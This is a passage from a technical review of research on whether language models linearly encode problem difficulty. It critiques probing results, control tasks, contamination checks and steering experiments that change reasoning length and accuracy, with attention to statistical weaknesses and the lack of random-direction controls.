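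Activations from after the model has started writing differ between attempts, so they could contain more information. Bulut tested this with 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. A probe on the first four tokens of the answer had an AUROC of 0.849 when he pooled attempts at different problems, but 0.496 when he compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough failures. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.59 by the sixteenth token. Bulut concludes that the early probe picks up information about the prompt that fades as the model writes. Lee and colleagues' difficulty readings stayed steady through three quarters of an answer, so the fading may depend on the model or on what the probe predicts.

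Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost as little signal in agents. They ran two open-weight models ten times each on 500 software tasks and fitted probes to activations from the first ten turns. Within the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations did contain other information, since probes could identify the software project almost perfectly and recover the length of the run with an R² of up to 0.98. For one of the models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, though a weaker signal remains possible. Some information about the outcome does appear later. In a separate collection of runs by weaker models, a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

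Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a clearer early signal. The 2.6-billion-parameter model is "looped", meaning it runs the same layers four times for each token. It had to decide whether statements followed from a set of facts and rules. The probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. On a set of 1,164 questions, the probe was tested on 73 held-out pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and scored the right answer higher in 74% of them.

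A TF-IDF model using the same prompt and tokens scored 75%, so the visible text was enough for this distinction. The signal was also concentrated in pairs where the language model stated the wrong answer sooner than the right one. The same comparison gave 53% on GSM8K and 57% for a related model, neither clearly above chance.

Kirin's results across different questions are more relevant to pre-generation probes. A baseline that combined the model's confidence in its first 48 tokens with six facts about the question, including prompt length and the number of steps in the proof, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.681. The activations over the same tokens scored 0.683. Adding the activation at the end of the prompt to the baseline raised its AUROC only to 0.709, so on this task the pre-generation activation added little to confidence and simple features of the question. However, the baseline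 had an unfair advantage because the six facts included which answer was correct.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Probes can learn these random labels because most words in the test set also appear in the training set. Selectivity, the gap in accuracy between real and random labels, was 26 percentage points for a linear probe (97.2% against 71.2%) and only 4.5 points for a small neural network.

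Whole problems don't repeat in this way, so if a researcher shuffles the difficulty labels, nothing the probe memorises in training helps with a new problem. The expected score is then chance, even for a very flexible probe, and a higher score would point to a fault in the procedure, such as copies of the same problem in both sets. The check is still worth running, because when Kirin trained probes on shuffled labels to rank finished answers, they chose a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find the reason.

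Ordinary shuffling of the difficulty labels cannot rule out topic as an explanation. A probe that detects only topic would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that activations encode the target property. Selectivity is also difficult to compare between models, because accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one.

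A more useful control would shuffle difficulty labels only among problems on the same topic. Each topic would keep its average difficulty, so a probe that relied on topic alone would do about as well as before, and a drop in score would mean the probe had used other information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design to control for a different confound, the position of an activation in the model's reasoning. Its probes predict whether the model can recover the right answer. Shuffling the labels within each position lowered their AUROC by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the probes were using more than position. The same test on DeepMath would need only the topic labels that Lee and colleagues already used.

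### Problems seen in training

AMC and AIME problems have circulated online for years, usually with their solutions and their position in the contest. Later problems in these contests tend to be harder, so a model that has memorised a problem's position could encode its difficulty without assessing the text. Memorisation could also distort the model's own success rate, because a model may recall an answer it could not have derived.

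Some researchers have tried to rule out memorised solutions. Lee and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because it came out after Qwen2.5. That offers limited protection, since He and colleagues took most of its problems from an online forum, where many could have been public for years. Lugoloobi and colleagues took a stronger precaution by splitting LiveCodeBench by each model's release date. Their probes still predicted success on LiveCodeBench better than chance, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain those scores.

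None of these studies directly tests whether memorised problems raise a probe's accuracy. A researcher could test this by comparing the probe's accuracy on contest problems from before and after the model's training cutoff, with the same mix of contests in both groups. Another test would be to rewrite old problems with new names and numbers while keeping their difficulty about the same.

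## Experiments in which steering changed reasoning length or accuracy

Steering tests whether a model uses the difficulty information that a probe can read. Three teams changed output length, accuracy or both by steering models along difficulty directions, but their results conflict. One small model became more accurate when steered towards "easy", while a group of reasoning models became slightly more accurate when steered towards "hard".

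### Pushing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the weights of a probe for human-rated AMC difficulty, at strengths from −3 to +3, and recorded the share of MATH500 problems it solved in one attempt. They don't say which layer's probe they used, or at which layers and token positions they added its weights.

The values of α are also hard to interpret. Adding αw shifts the probe's own prediction by a fixed amount:

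w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

The AMC labels run from 0 to 1. If ‖w‖² were 0.1, α = 3 would raise the predicted difficulty by 0.3, more than one standard deviation of the labels. If ‖w‖² were 0.001, the same α would raise it by only 0.003.

Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at α = −3. The outputs became shorter and contained more Python code. Steering towards "hard" made the outputs longer and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at α = 1, which raised accuracy on the hard ones.

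One of the paper's examples suggests that the improvement may come from stopping the model from repeating itself. The task is to find how many positive numbers there are if their sum is 96, the sum of their squares is 144, and the sum of their cubes is 216. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σa²)² is at most Σa · Σa³, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are equal. Here both are 20,736, so every number is 144/96 = 1.5, and there are 96/1.5 = 64 of them. At α = −3 the model set out a solution using Python and answered 64. Without steering, and also at α = +3, it repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. Steering didn't correct a mistake in reasoning on this problem, because the unsteered output contained no reasoning.

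Breakdowns like this could account for both the higher accuracy and the shorter output. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, the same model started at 64.7% on MATH500, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. If, hypothetically, 10% of its outputs repeated themselves until they hit the limit and the rest averaged 700 tokens, the model would be solving 72% of the problems where it didn't get stuck. If steering stopped the repetition and the model did equally well on the problems where it had been stuck, its accuracy would rise by 7 points and its average output would fall from 930 tokens to 700. Those problems are probably harder than average, so the real gain would be smaller. Comparing accuracy only on problems where the unsteered model finishes normally would show whether anything else had improved.

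Lugoloobi and Russell partly accept this explanation, crediting the gain to less "hallucination", their term for this kind of repetition. They also suggest that a refined representation of difficulty may be functionally important for mathematical reasoning. To support that, they would need to show that steering along the difficulty direction has an effect that steering along an arbitrary direction doesn't, but they report no test with a random vector. They acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model, the only one they steered.

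Qwen's mathematics models are an awkward choice for such a test, because changes unrelated to difficulty also improve them a great deal. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models did about 60% better without the prompt template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% over the default prompt. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

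The extra Python code fits this pattern. Lugoloobi and Russell note that reinforcement learning also made their model write more code, and suggest that training and steering share a mechanism. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists an existing tendency towards code-style reasoning as one of three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. If Qwen's mathematics models already have a more accurate method that involves code, many kinds of disturbance might make them switch to it.

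Another of the three explanations is memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering that helps a model recall a familiar solution would raise its score on this test without improving its reasoning. These results come from the 7-billion-parameter model, so they are a reason for caution about the smaller model's gain but don't prove that memorisation caused it.

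### Predicting reasoning length from the prompt

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought between two special markers before they answer. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang et al., 2025) investigates whether the length of this reasoning is set in advance. The experiments used four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team.

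A linear probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning. The data were problems from MATH, with nine tenths used for fitting and one tenth for testing. The probe was fitted with Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares and so sets many weights to exactly zero. Predicted and actual lengths had correlations above 0.8, reaching 0.84 in the main example and 0.85 for a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. Deeper layers gave better predictions.

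Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning before they start, but the correlation alone is too weak to show this. A model that has no plan and simply reasons until it finds an answer will still take longer on hard problems, so a probe that recognises hard problems will still predict length. To show that a plan exists, researchers have to change the supposed plan and see the length change with it.

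The steering direction came from difficulty labels. At each layer, subtracting the average activation for MATH level 1 from the average for each of levels 2 to 5 gave four difference-in-means vectors, which pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.99 at the best layer and above 0.9 elsewhere. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning each level needed.

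The cosines somewhat overstate the agreement between the four vectors, because all four subtract the same level 1 average. Even if the five averages were unrelated random vectors of equal length, the four differences would have cosines of about 0.5 with each other. The vectors' growing lengths strengthen the case for a single direction. If the level 5 vector were four times as long as the level 2 vector and had a cosine of 0.99 with it, the step from level 2 to level 5 would have a cosine of 0.98 with the step from level 1 to level 2. Activations would then move along nearly one line as problems get harder.

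### Steering reasoning models towards "hard"

Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors at each layer and added α times that layer's average at every token position, with α between −0.2 and 0.2. Each layer passes its running total to the next, so even small additions can accumulate. If the vectors were identical at all 28 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model and nothing counteracted them, additions with α = 0.2 would total 5.6 times the vector.

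For each problem they drew eight attempts of up to 16,384 tokens and averaged the results. Negative α shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while positive α usually lengthened it. The final answer stayed about the same length. The table shows a typical result and two exceptions, with the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy in each cell. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and in the code execution test the model must predict what a program will return.

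| Model and test | α = −0.2 | α = −0.1 | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 1,022; 5.7% | 5,251; 22.3% | 6,998; 33.9% | 7,876; 40.2% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 886; 15.4% | 3,910; 23.2% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,927; 51.6% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code execution | 1,972; 26.3% | 3,113; 18.3% | 4,682; 8.7% | 7,121; 2.3% | 10,482; 0.8% |

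In the 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning length changes as the planning account predicts. But at α = −0.2 the model scores 5.7% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which means it often gives no usable answer. Steering strongly towards "easy" therefore does more than make the model stop thinking early. The rise to 40% at positive α may likewise come partly from more usable answers, not only from better reasoning.

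Steering can shorten a model's output on one task and lengthen it on another. The 14-billion-parameter model writes less on GPQA when steered in either direction. At α = 0.2, its output falls from 7,299 to 6,494 tokens on code generation, but its reasoning grows from 1,428 to 2,198 tokens on code execution.

For the smallest model, code execution reverses the effect on accuracy. Sheng and colleagues examined its outputs and found that when it wrote too much, it tended to stop following the instructions or reach the length limit. Steering it towards "easy" helped it avoid both. DeepSeek built this model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Lugoloobi and Russell steered. Their example of endless repetition is a similar failure.

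Sheng and colleagues steered the models towards "easy" on easy problems, using level 1 MATH500 and 100 general-knowledge questions. This shortened the reasoning substantially without lowering accuracy. In one case, the unsteered 32-billion-parameter model used 2,253 tokens on the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. It paired the terms, got −50, and then checked the result by several other methods, whereas the steered model stopped after pairing the terms.

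The experiment also leaves open when the direction affects reasoning length. Sheng and colleagues calculated the vectors from activations at the end of the prompt but added them at every position, including those where the model was already reasoning. Each addition could have directly affected the model's decision to continue or stop at that position. If they had added the vectors only while the model read the prompt and the length had still changed, that would have been much better evidence that the model plans the length in advance.

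### The marker that ends the reasoning

A reasoning model stops thinking when it produces the marker that closes its reasoning. The model chooses each token using scores called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Sheng and colleagues found that steering with negative α raised the closing marker's logit and steering with positive α lowered it. This logit changed much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole text. Steering may therefore change reasoning length by making the model more or less likely to stop at every step.

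They argue that steering does more than this, because it also changed the logits of words associated with reflection, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". But most of these changes are negligible. At α = 0.2, the logit of "Wait" rises by less than one ten-millionth. Of the four words they list, only "Alright" changes noticeably, and mainly under negative steering. Its logit falls by 0.20 at α = −0.2 and rises by 0.006 at α = 0.2.

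Sheng and colleagues also changed the closing marker's logit directly, multiplying it by 2 or by 0.8, and ran the models on MATH500. With a factor of 0.8, all five models wrote far more reasoning, produced almost no answer and scored near zero. With a factor of 2, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. They conclude that the changed logit is a result of planning and not its cause.

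Multiplying the closing marker's logit is a poor imitation of steering, though. If the logit is 20 where the model would normally stop, a factor of 0.8 lowers it by 4 and divides the odds of stopping by about 55. A fairer comparison would add a small constant to the logit, equal to the average change that steering produces. If that gave the same lengths and accuracies as steering, the change in the marker's logit would be enough to explain steering's effects on both.

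Doubling the logit seemed to improve accuracy for two models, from 93.4% to 94.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 94.1% to 95.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Steering gave the same models smaller gains on the same test.

### How large the accuracy gains are

These are the gains in percentage points that Sheng and colleagues report for positive steering. OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

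| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.23 | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.48 | 4.58 | 0.67 | 1.91 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.38 | 5.83 | 0.83 | 2.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.62 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 1.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.13 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

AIME 2024 accounts for 72% to 91% of each average gain, but it has only 30 problems. With eight attempts per problem, a model gives 240 answers, so the largest gain in the table, 5.83 points, is 14 more correct answers, and the gain of 1.25 points is three more.

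An unchanged model's scores vary by similar amounts when it is tested repeatedly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with AIME 2024 among the tests where scores varied most. Scores vary less when they are averaged over several attempts. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) evaluated one model on AIME 2024 sixteen times, using eight attempts per problem each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so most of the AIME gains could be due to chance if each came from a single comparison.

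Each of the 15 results probably reflects more than one comparison. Sheng and colleagues tested four positive strengths and write that accuracy stops improving, or falls, beyond a certain point. They describe no separate set of problems for choosing the strength. If they picked the best of the four on the test itself, luck would raise the result. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points and no real effect, the best of four would beat the unsteered model by about 2 points on average. The five AIME gains average 3.3 points. Picking the best strength would also tend to produce results with no losses, and none of the 15 is a loss.

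The R1-trained Llama model was more sensitive to steering, so it was steered at strengths a tenth as large. It scored 38.96% on AIME 2024 without steering, and 38.75%, 37.08%, 42.50% and 41.67% at the four positive strengths, from weakest to strongest. The best steered score is 3.5 points above the unsteered score, but the average of the four is only 1.0 point above it.

The losses from pushing towards "easy" are much less likely to be due to chance. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same Llama model fell from 82.8% to 75.2% at its strongest negative setting. On code execution, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 79.5% to 52.1%. From the same baseline, it rose to 93.6% at α = 0.15 and 86.0% at α = 0.2. The gain at α = 0.15 is far larger than any in the table, so longer reasoning probably helps on some tasks, but the evidence for an improvement on competition mathematics is weak.

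Sheng and colleagues don't report a control experiment that steers with random vectors. Their comparison with random tokens shows which logits the difficulty vector changes, but not what another vector would do. Gjølbye and colleagues ran random-vector controls on one of the same models and found that neither a difficulty direction nor a random one changed its reasoning length by more than 5%.

Directions unrelated to difficulty labels can also control reasoning length. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models along a direction associated with finishing, which could shorten or prolong their reasoning. At low strengths, accuracy changed by only about 1%, while at high strengths the extra length was mostly repetition. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a direction for confidence in an answer. Steering towards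 confidence partway through the reasoning shortened responses by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering away from it lengthened them by 2,511. Sheng's vector may work because hard problems differ from easy ones in expected confidence or in how far the model is from finishing. If so, its effect on length does not prove that the model uses an estimate of difficulty.

### Rescaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues changed the strength of existing signals instead of adding a vector. An attention head's output is one part of what a layer adds to the activation, so they could measure how far each head in the last layer moved the activation along their DeepMath probe's direction. For each head, they silenced all the others, averaged its contribution separately over level 9 and level 3 problems, and took the difference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four heads (7, 8, 16 and 23) contributed more on hard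 problems and four (10 to 13) contributed more on easy ones.

To make problems look harder, the researchers doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut that of the "easy" heads to a tenth. They did the reverse to make problems look easier. The probe's readings moved as intended. For level 3 problems, the average reading rose from 2.7 to 3.8 with the first change and fell to 1.6 with the second. This was almost certain to happen, because the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on that same probe.

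The effect on length was less expected. When Lee and colleagues made problems look harder, Qwen wrote less:

| DeepMath level | Unchanged (tokens) | Made to look harder (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 809 | 692 | −14.5% |
| 3.5 | 971 | 848 | −12.7% |
| 4 | 1,108 | 938 | −15.3% |
| 4.5 | 1,009 | 980 | −2.9% |
| 5 | 1,060 | 1,015 | −4.2% |

They interpret this as a tendency to give up on hard problems, and note that some models write much less on very difficult problems even without intervention. But in the range they tested, Qwen normally writes more as problems get harder. The intervention raised the reading for level 3 problems to 3.8, close to level 4, where the unchanged model writes about 1,100 tokens. If the model were treating these problems as level 4 problems, it should have written more than 809 tokens, but it wrote 692.

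The choice of layer also matters. Lee and colleagues changed only the last layer, whose output no later layer uses. To compute the next token, the model uses the outputs of lower layers, which the rescaling doesn't change. The rescaling can therefore affect later computation only by changing which tokens the model picks, so it can't directly make the model treat the problem as harder.

### What the control heads did

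Because the same probe had both chosen the heads and measured the effect, Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test. They fitted the first probe, chose the heads and measured the effect on separate parts of the data, using a newly fitted probe for the measurement. As controls, they also rescaled heads with outputs similar in size to those of the chosen heads ("size-matched" in the table) and random heads (averaged over five draws). The table shows how far each intervention moved the new probe's prediction. "DeepSeek" is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

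| Intended effect | Heads | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | Size-matched | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | Size-matched | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the controls had "substantially weaker effects or even the opposite direction". That holds for making problems look easier in DeepSeek and Llama, but not in Qwen, the model behind their main result, where random heads lowered the predicted difficulty almost three times as much as the selected ones. The attempt to make problems look harder to Qwen slightly lowered the new probe's prediction, although the original probe's had risen by up to 1.3. In DeepSeek, size-matched heads raised the prediction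 more than twice as much as the heads chosen to raise it.

A separate classifier of easy and hard problems gave similar results for the "easier" intervention. Its prediction moved in the intended direction for DeepSeek (−0.105) and Llama (−0.100), but slightly in the opposite direction for Qwen (+0.023).

Intervening on the selected heads changed how much the models wrote. Making problems look easier shortened Qwen's outputs by 108 tokens, leaving them about 90 tokens shorter than with either kind of control. Making problems look harder also shortened them, so Qwen's output length doesn't simply follow the intended difficulty. This "harder" intervention shortened Qwen's outputs by 36 tokens less than the same change to size-matched heads. In DeepSeek, both interventions gave shorter outputs than the same change to size-matched heads, by 101 tokens for "harder" and 49 for "easier".

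Llama gives the cleanest result on length. Making problems look harder lengthened its outputs by 267 tokens relative to no intervention, 365 relative to random heads, and 289 relative to size-matched heads. The same intervention changed the new probe's reading by only 0.003. The heads clearly influence Llama's output, but such a small change in measured difficulty can't explain the extra length.

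Lee and colleagues list nine comparisons of length, all statistically significant. Three models, two interventions and three reference conditions allow 18 comparisons. The nine missing ones include the original finding, which was the effect of "harder" on Qwen relative to no intervention. Lee and colleagues measured length but not accuracy, so we don't know whether Qwen's shorter answers were worse.

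### How the directions of the effects compare

The table sets out what a push towards "hard" did in each case.

| Study | Model and test | Output length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | Longer | Mostly lower |
| Sheng and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen models and QwQ-32B, competition mathematics | Generally longer | Slightly higher at the best strengths |
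| Sheng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | Shorter | About the same |
| Sheng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code execution | Longer | Lower |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepMath | Shorter | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DeepMath | Longer | Not measured |

The three teams used different directions, strengths and places to intervene, so a disagreement between two rows could come from the method as easily as from the model. Sheng and colleagues used the same method throughout, so their rows are easier to compare. Even so, steering towards "hard" lengthened reasoning on some tasks and shortened it on others. It slightly improved R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on competition mathematics but eliminated nearly all of its accuracy on code execution.

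## Steering tests with random-direction controls, and why results disagree

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disturbs the computation, so it can change the output even if the vector has nothing to do with difficulty. Researchers usually control for this by adding random vectors of the same size. Gjølbye and colleagues ran this control on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Sheng and colleagues had also steered, and found that a difficulty direction changed reasoning length no more than a random one.

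This was one of four tests they ran on the difficulty direction. They were mainly interested in the shape of the path that activations follow during reasoning, so most of the results concern that shape, not the model's behaviour.

### How direct the path of activations is

As a model writes, its activation at a given layer changes with every token and traces a path. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded a point every ten tokens and defined directness as the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the length of the path between them:

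D = ‖h_T − h_0‖ / Σ ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖

Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north ends up 5 km from the start after walking 7 km, so the directness is 5/7, or 0.71. A straight path has a directness of 1.

Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they are longer. A random walk of 100 unit steps typically ends about 10 units from its start, which gives a directness of 0.1. With 10,000 steps, the distance is about 100 and the directness is 0.01. Models write more on hard problems, so their paths on those problems look less direct whatever the model is doing.

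To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues used each model's results to estimate how directness falls with the logarithm of reasoning length. They subtracted this estimate and correlated the remainder with pooled-model difficulty. For six reasoning models on Codeforces problems, the median correlation went from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it. On hard programming problems, these models' paths are more direct than their length would predict. The matched ordinary models had a median correlation of −0.04, and on MATH the correlations for both groups were close to zero.

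The result depends on the correction formula. One alternative gave almost the same ranking of the models (0.96), but two others did not (−0.003 and −0.62).

### Removing difficulty from recorded activations

The tests are meant to show whether the difficulty direction is responsible for this corrected correlation. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted ridge probes at several layers and at ten points along the reasoning, and used the weights of the best probe as the direction. The direction therefore comes from activations during reasoning rather than from before the first output token.

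They first deleted the direction from the recorded activations, replacing each activation h with h − (h·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1. On Codeforces, the correlation at the middle layer was 0.4829 both before and after. Deleting random directions made just as little difference.

Deleting one direction can leave others that also predict difficulty, so they kept fitting new probes and deleting their directions until the probes could predict almost nothing. Three rounds reduced the probe's R² from 0.215 to 0.012 on Codeforces, and six rounds reduced it from 0.295 to 0.017 on MATH. The correlations barely changed, going from 0.4829 to 0.4828 on Codeforces and from 0.1734 to 0.1737 on MATH.

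Neither result is surprising, because the activations have 3,584 entries and directness depends on all of them. If movement along the path were spread evenly over all directions, deleting three would reduce each squared distance by 0.08%, and the numerator and denominator would shrink together. Deleting a direction could change the result only if that direction accounted for much of the path's movement, but a model can rely on a direction that accounts for very little.

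Gjølbye and colleagues also edited the activations after the model had finished writing, so the model never computed anything from the edited versions. The deletions show that linearly readable difficulty contributes almost nothing to the shape of the path, but not whether the model would reason for less time, or fail more often, without that information.

The third test was a mediation analysis, which estimated how much of the link between difficulty and directness runs through the difficulty estimate in the prompt's activations. Gjølbye and colleagues took the variation in directness that a prompt probe's predictions explain and divided it by the variation that the difficulty labels explain. The ratio was 0.17 on Codeforces, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 3.16, and 5.0 on MATH, with an interval from 0.75 to 371. They conclude that the difficulty estimate does not mediate the link, but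 the Codeforces interval is compatible with almost any answer, and the MATH interval is too wide to give a usable estimate of the ratio.

### Steering against random and orthogonal directions

Only the fourth test changed a running model. Gjølbye and colleagues added ασd to the activation at one layer, at every token of the reasoning. σ is the standard deviation of the probe's training activations along d, so α = 1 shifts the activation by one standard deviation. They compared the difficulty direction with a random direction and with a direction orthogonal to the difficulty direction. In 3,584 dimensions, a random vector is almost orthogonal to any given direction (a typical cosine is 0.017), so the orthogonal control is effectively a second random one.

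The table gives the average reasoning length and the corrected correlation for five of the nine strengths, on Codeforces problems.

| α | Difficulty direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 39,490; 0.42 | 40,248; 0.35 | 38,197; 0.44 |
| −1 | 39,118; 0.38 | 40,468; 0.42 | 41,226; 0.41 |
| 0 | 39,279; 0.53 | 40,531; 0.37 | 38,894; 0.32 |
| 1 | 38,338; 0.46 | 40,906; 0.38 | 40,140; 0.34 |
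| 3 | 39,942; 0.36 | 40,188; 0.32 | 39,632; 0.45 |

Neither quantity rises or falls steadily with α for any of the three directions.

At α = 0 the researchers add nothing, so the three columns should differ only by chance. The correlations in that row run from 0.32 to 0.53, almost as wide a range as in the whole experiment (0.26 to 0.53). A moderate effect on directness could easily have gone unnoticed.

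The evidence on length is much stronger. A straight line fitted to the nine average lengths for the difficulty direction falls by about 500 tokens between α = −3 and α = 3, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2,300 to a rise of 1,300. So any lengthening from steering along this direction was probably no more than about 3%.

These average lengths all exceed the paper's stated limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The steering runs may have had a higher limit, or the lengths may be in another unit, such as characters. At four characters per token, 40,000 characters would be 10,000 tokens, close to the 8,964 that the same model averaged on code generation in Sheng and colleagues' experiments. A limit that cut off many answers could hide a lengthening effect, but it could not have stopped steering towards "easier" from shortening the answers.

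### Good decoders can be poor handles

The weights that best read a quantity from activations are often a bad choice for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries:

x₁ = difficulty + topic

x₂ = topic

"Topic" here is a number unrelated to difficulty, such as how abstract the subject is. The best decoder has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals the difficulty. But hard and easy problems differ on average only in x₁, so the difference in means points along (1, 0).

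A problem with difficulty 3 and topic 5 has the activation (8, 5). Adding (1, 0) gives (9, 5), which has difficulty 4 and the same topic. Adding the decoder's weights, (1, −1), gives (9, 4), which raises the difficulty to 5 but also changes the topic to 4. In an activation with thousands of entries, adding the decoder's weights could mostly change properties other than difficulty.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain imaging in which one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best classifier gives both sensors equally large weights, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal might cut in the wrong place. In their next example, the sensor with no information about the signal gets twice the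 weight of the sensor with that information.

Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ, which gives what they call an activation pattern. If difficulty has a variance of 1 and topic a variance of v, then

Σw = [[1 + v, v], [v, v]] · (1, −1) = (1, 0)

which is the direction along which hard and easy problems differ. Weights and pattern point the same way if the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally, but in general they don't.

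In real language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two for its probes, which predict whether an activation can lead the model to the right answer. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, so less than a tenth of the weights' squared length lay along the pattern. The pattern and the difference in means pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99.

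If difficulty probes behave similarly, this could explain much of the disagreement. Gjølbye and colleagues steered with ridge weights, while Sheng and colleagues used a difference in means. But Lugoloobi and Russell also steered with ridge weights, and their model's output length did change, although a general disturbance could have caused that.

A learned direction can pass a random-vector test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for correctness on 200 questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the model's results by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for an orthogonal one. Five other models also responded more to the learned direction. The paper used partial least squares, whose first direction is proportional to the covariance between activations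 and labels. If the paper steered with that first direction, it used a pattern rather than a decoder, which fits the argument of Haufe and colleagues.

### Other differences between the two experiments

The choice between weights and means is only one of several differences in method.

| | Sheng and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Difference in means | Ridge weights |
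| Source of the direction | End of the prompt | During reasoning, with length removed |
| Difficulty labels | MATH levels | Pooled-model difficulty |
| Layers steered | All | One, not named |
| Tokens steered | All | Reasoning only |
| Largest push | 0.2 times the difference in means, at each layer | 3 standard deviations |
| Token limit | 16,384 | 32,768, but averages exceed it |
| Random directions | No | Yes |

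To study difficulty separately from length, Gjølbye and colleagues adjusted both the activations and the difficulty labels before fitting their probe, subtracting the part of each that reasoning length could predict. This may have removed the part of the activations that could change length. Suppose one entry of the activation holds the model's planned length, another holds some further aspect of difficulty, and the model's reasoning always has exactly the planned length. After the subtraction, the first entry is zero for every problem, so the probe gives it no weight. Steering with that probe would leave the planned length unchanged, even though it fully determines how long the model reasons.

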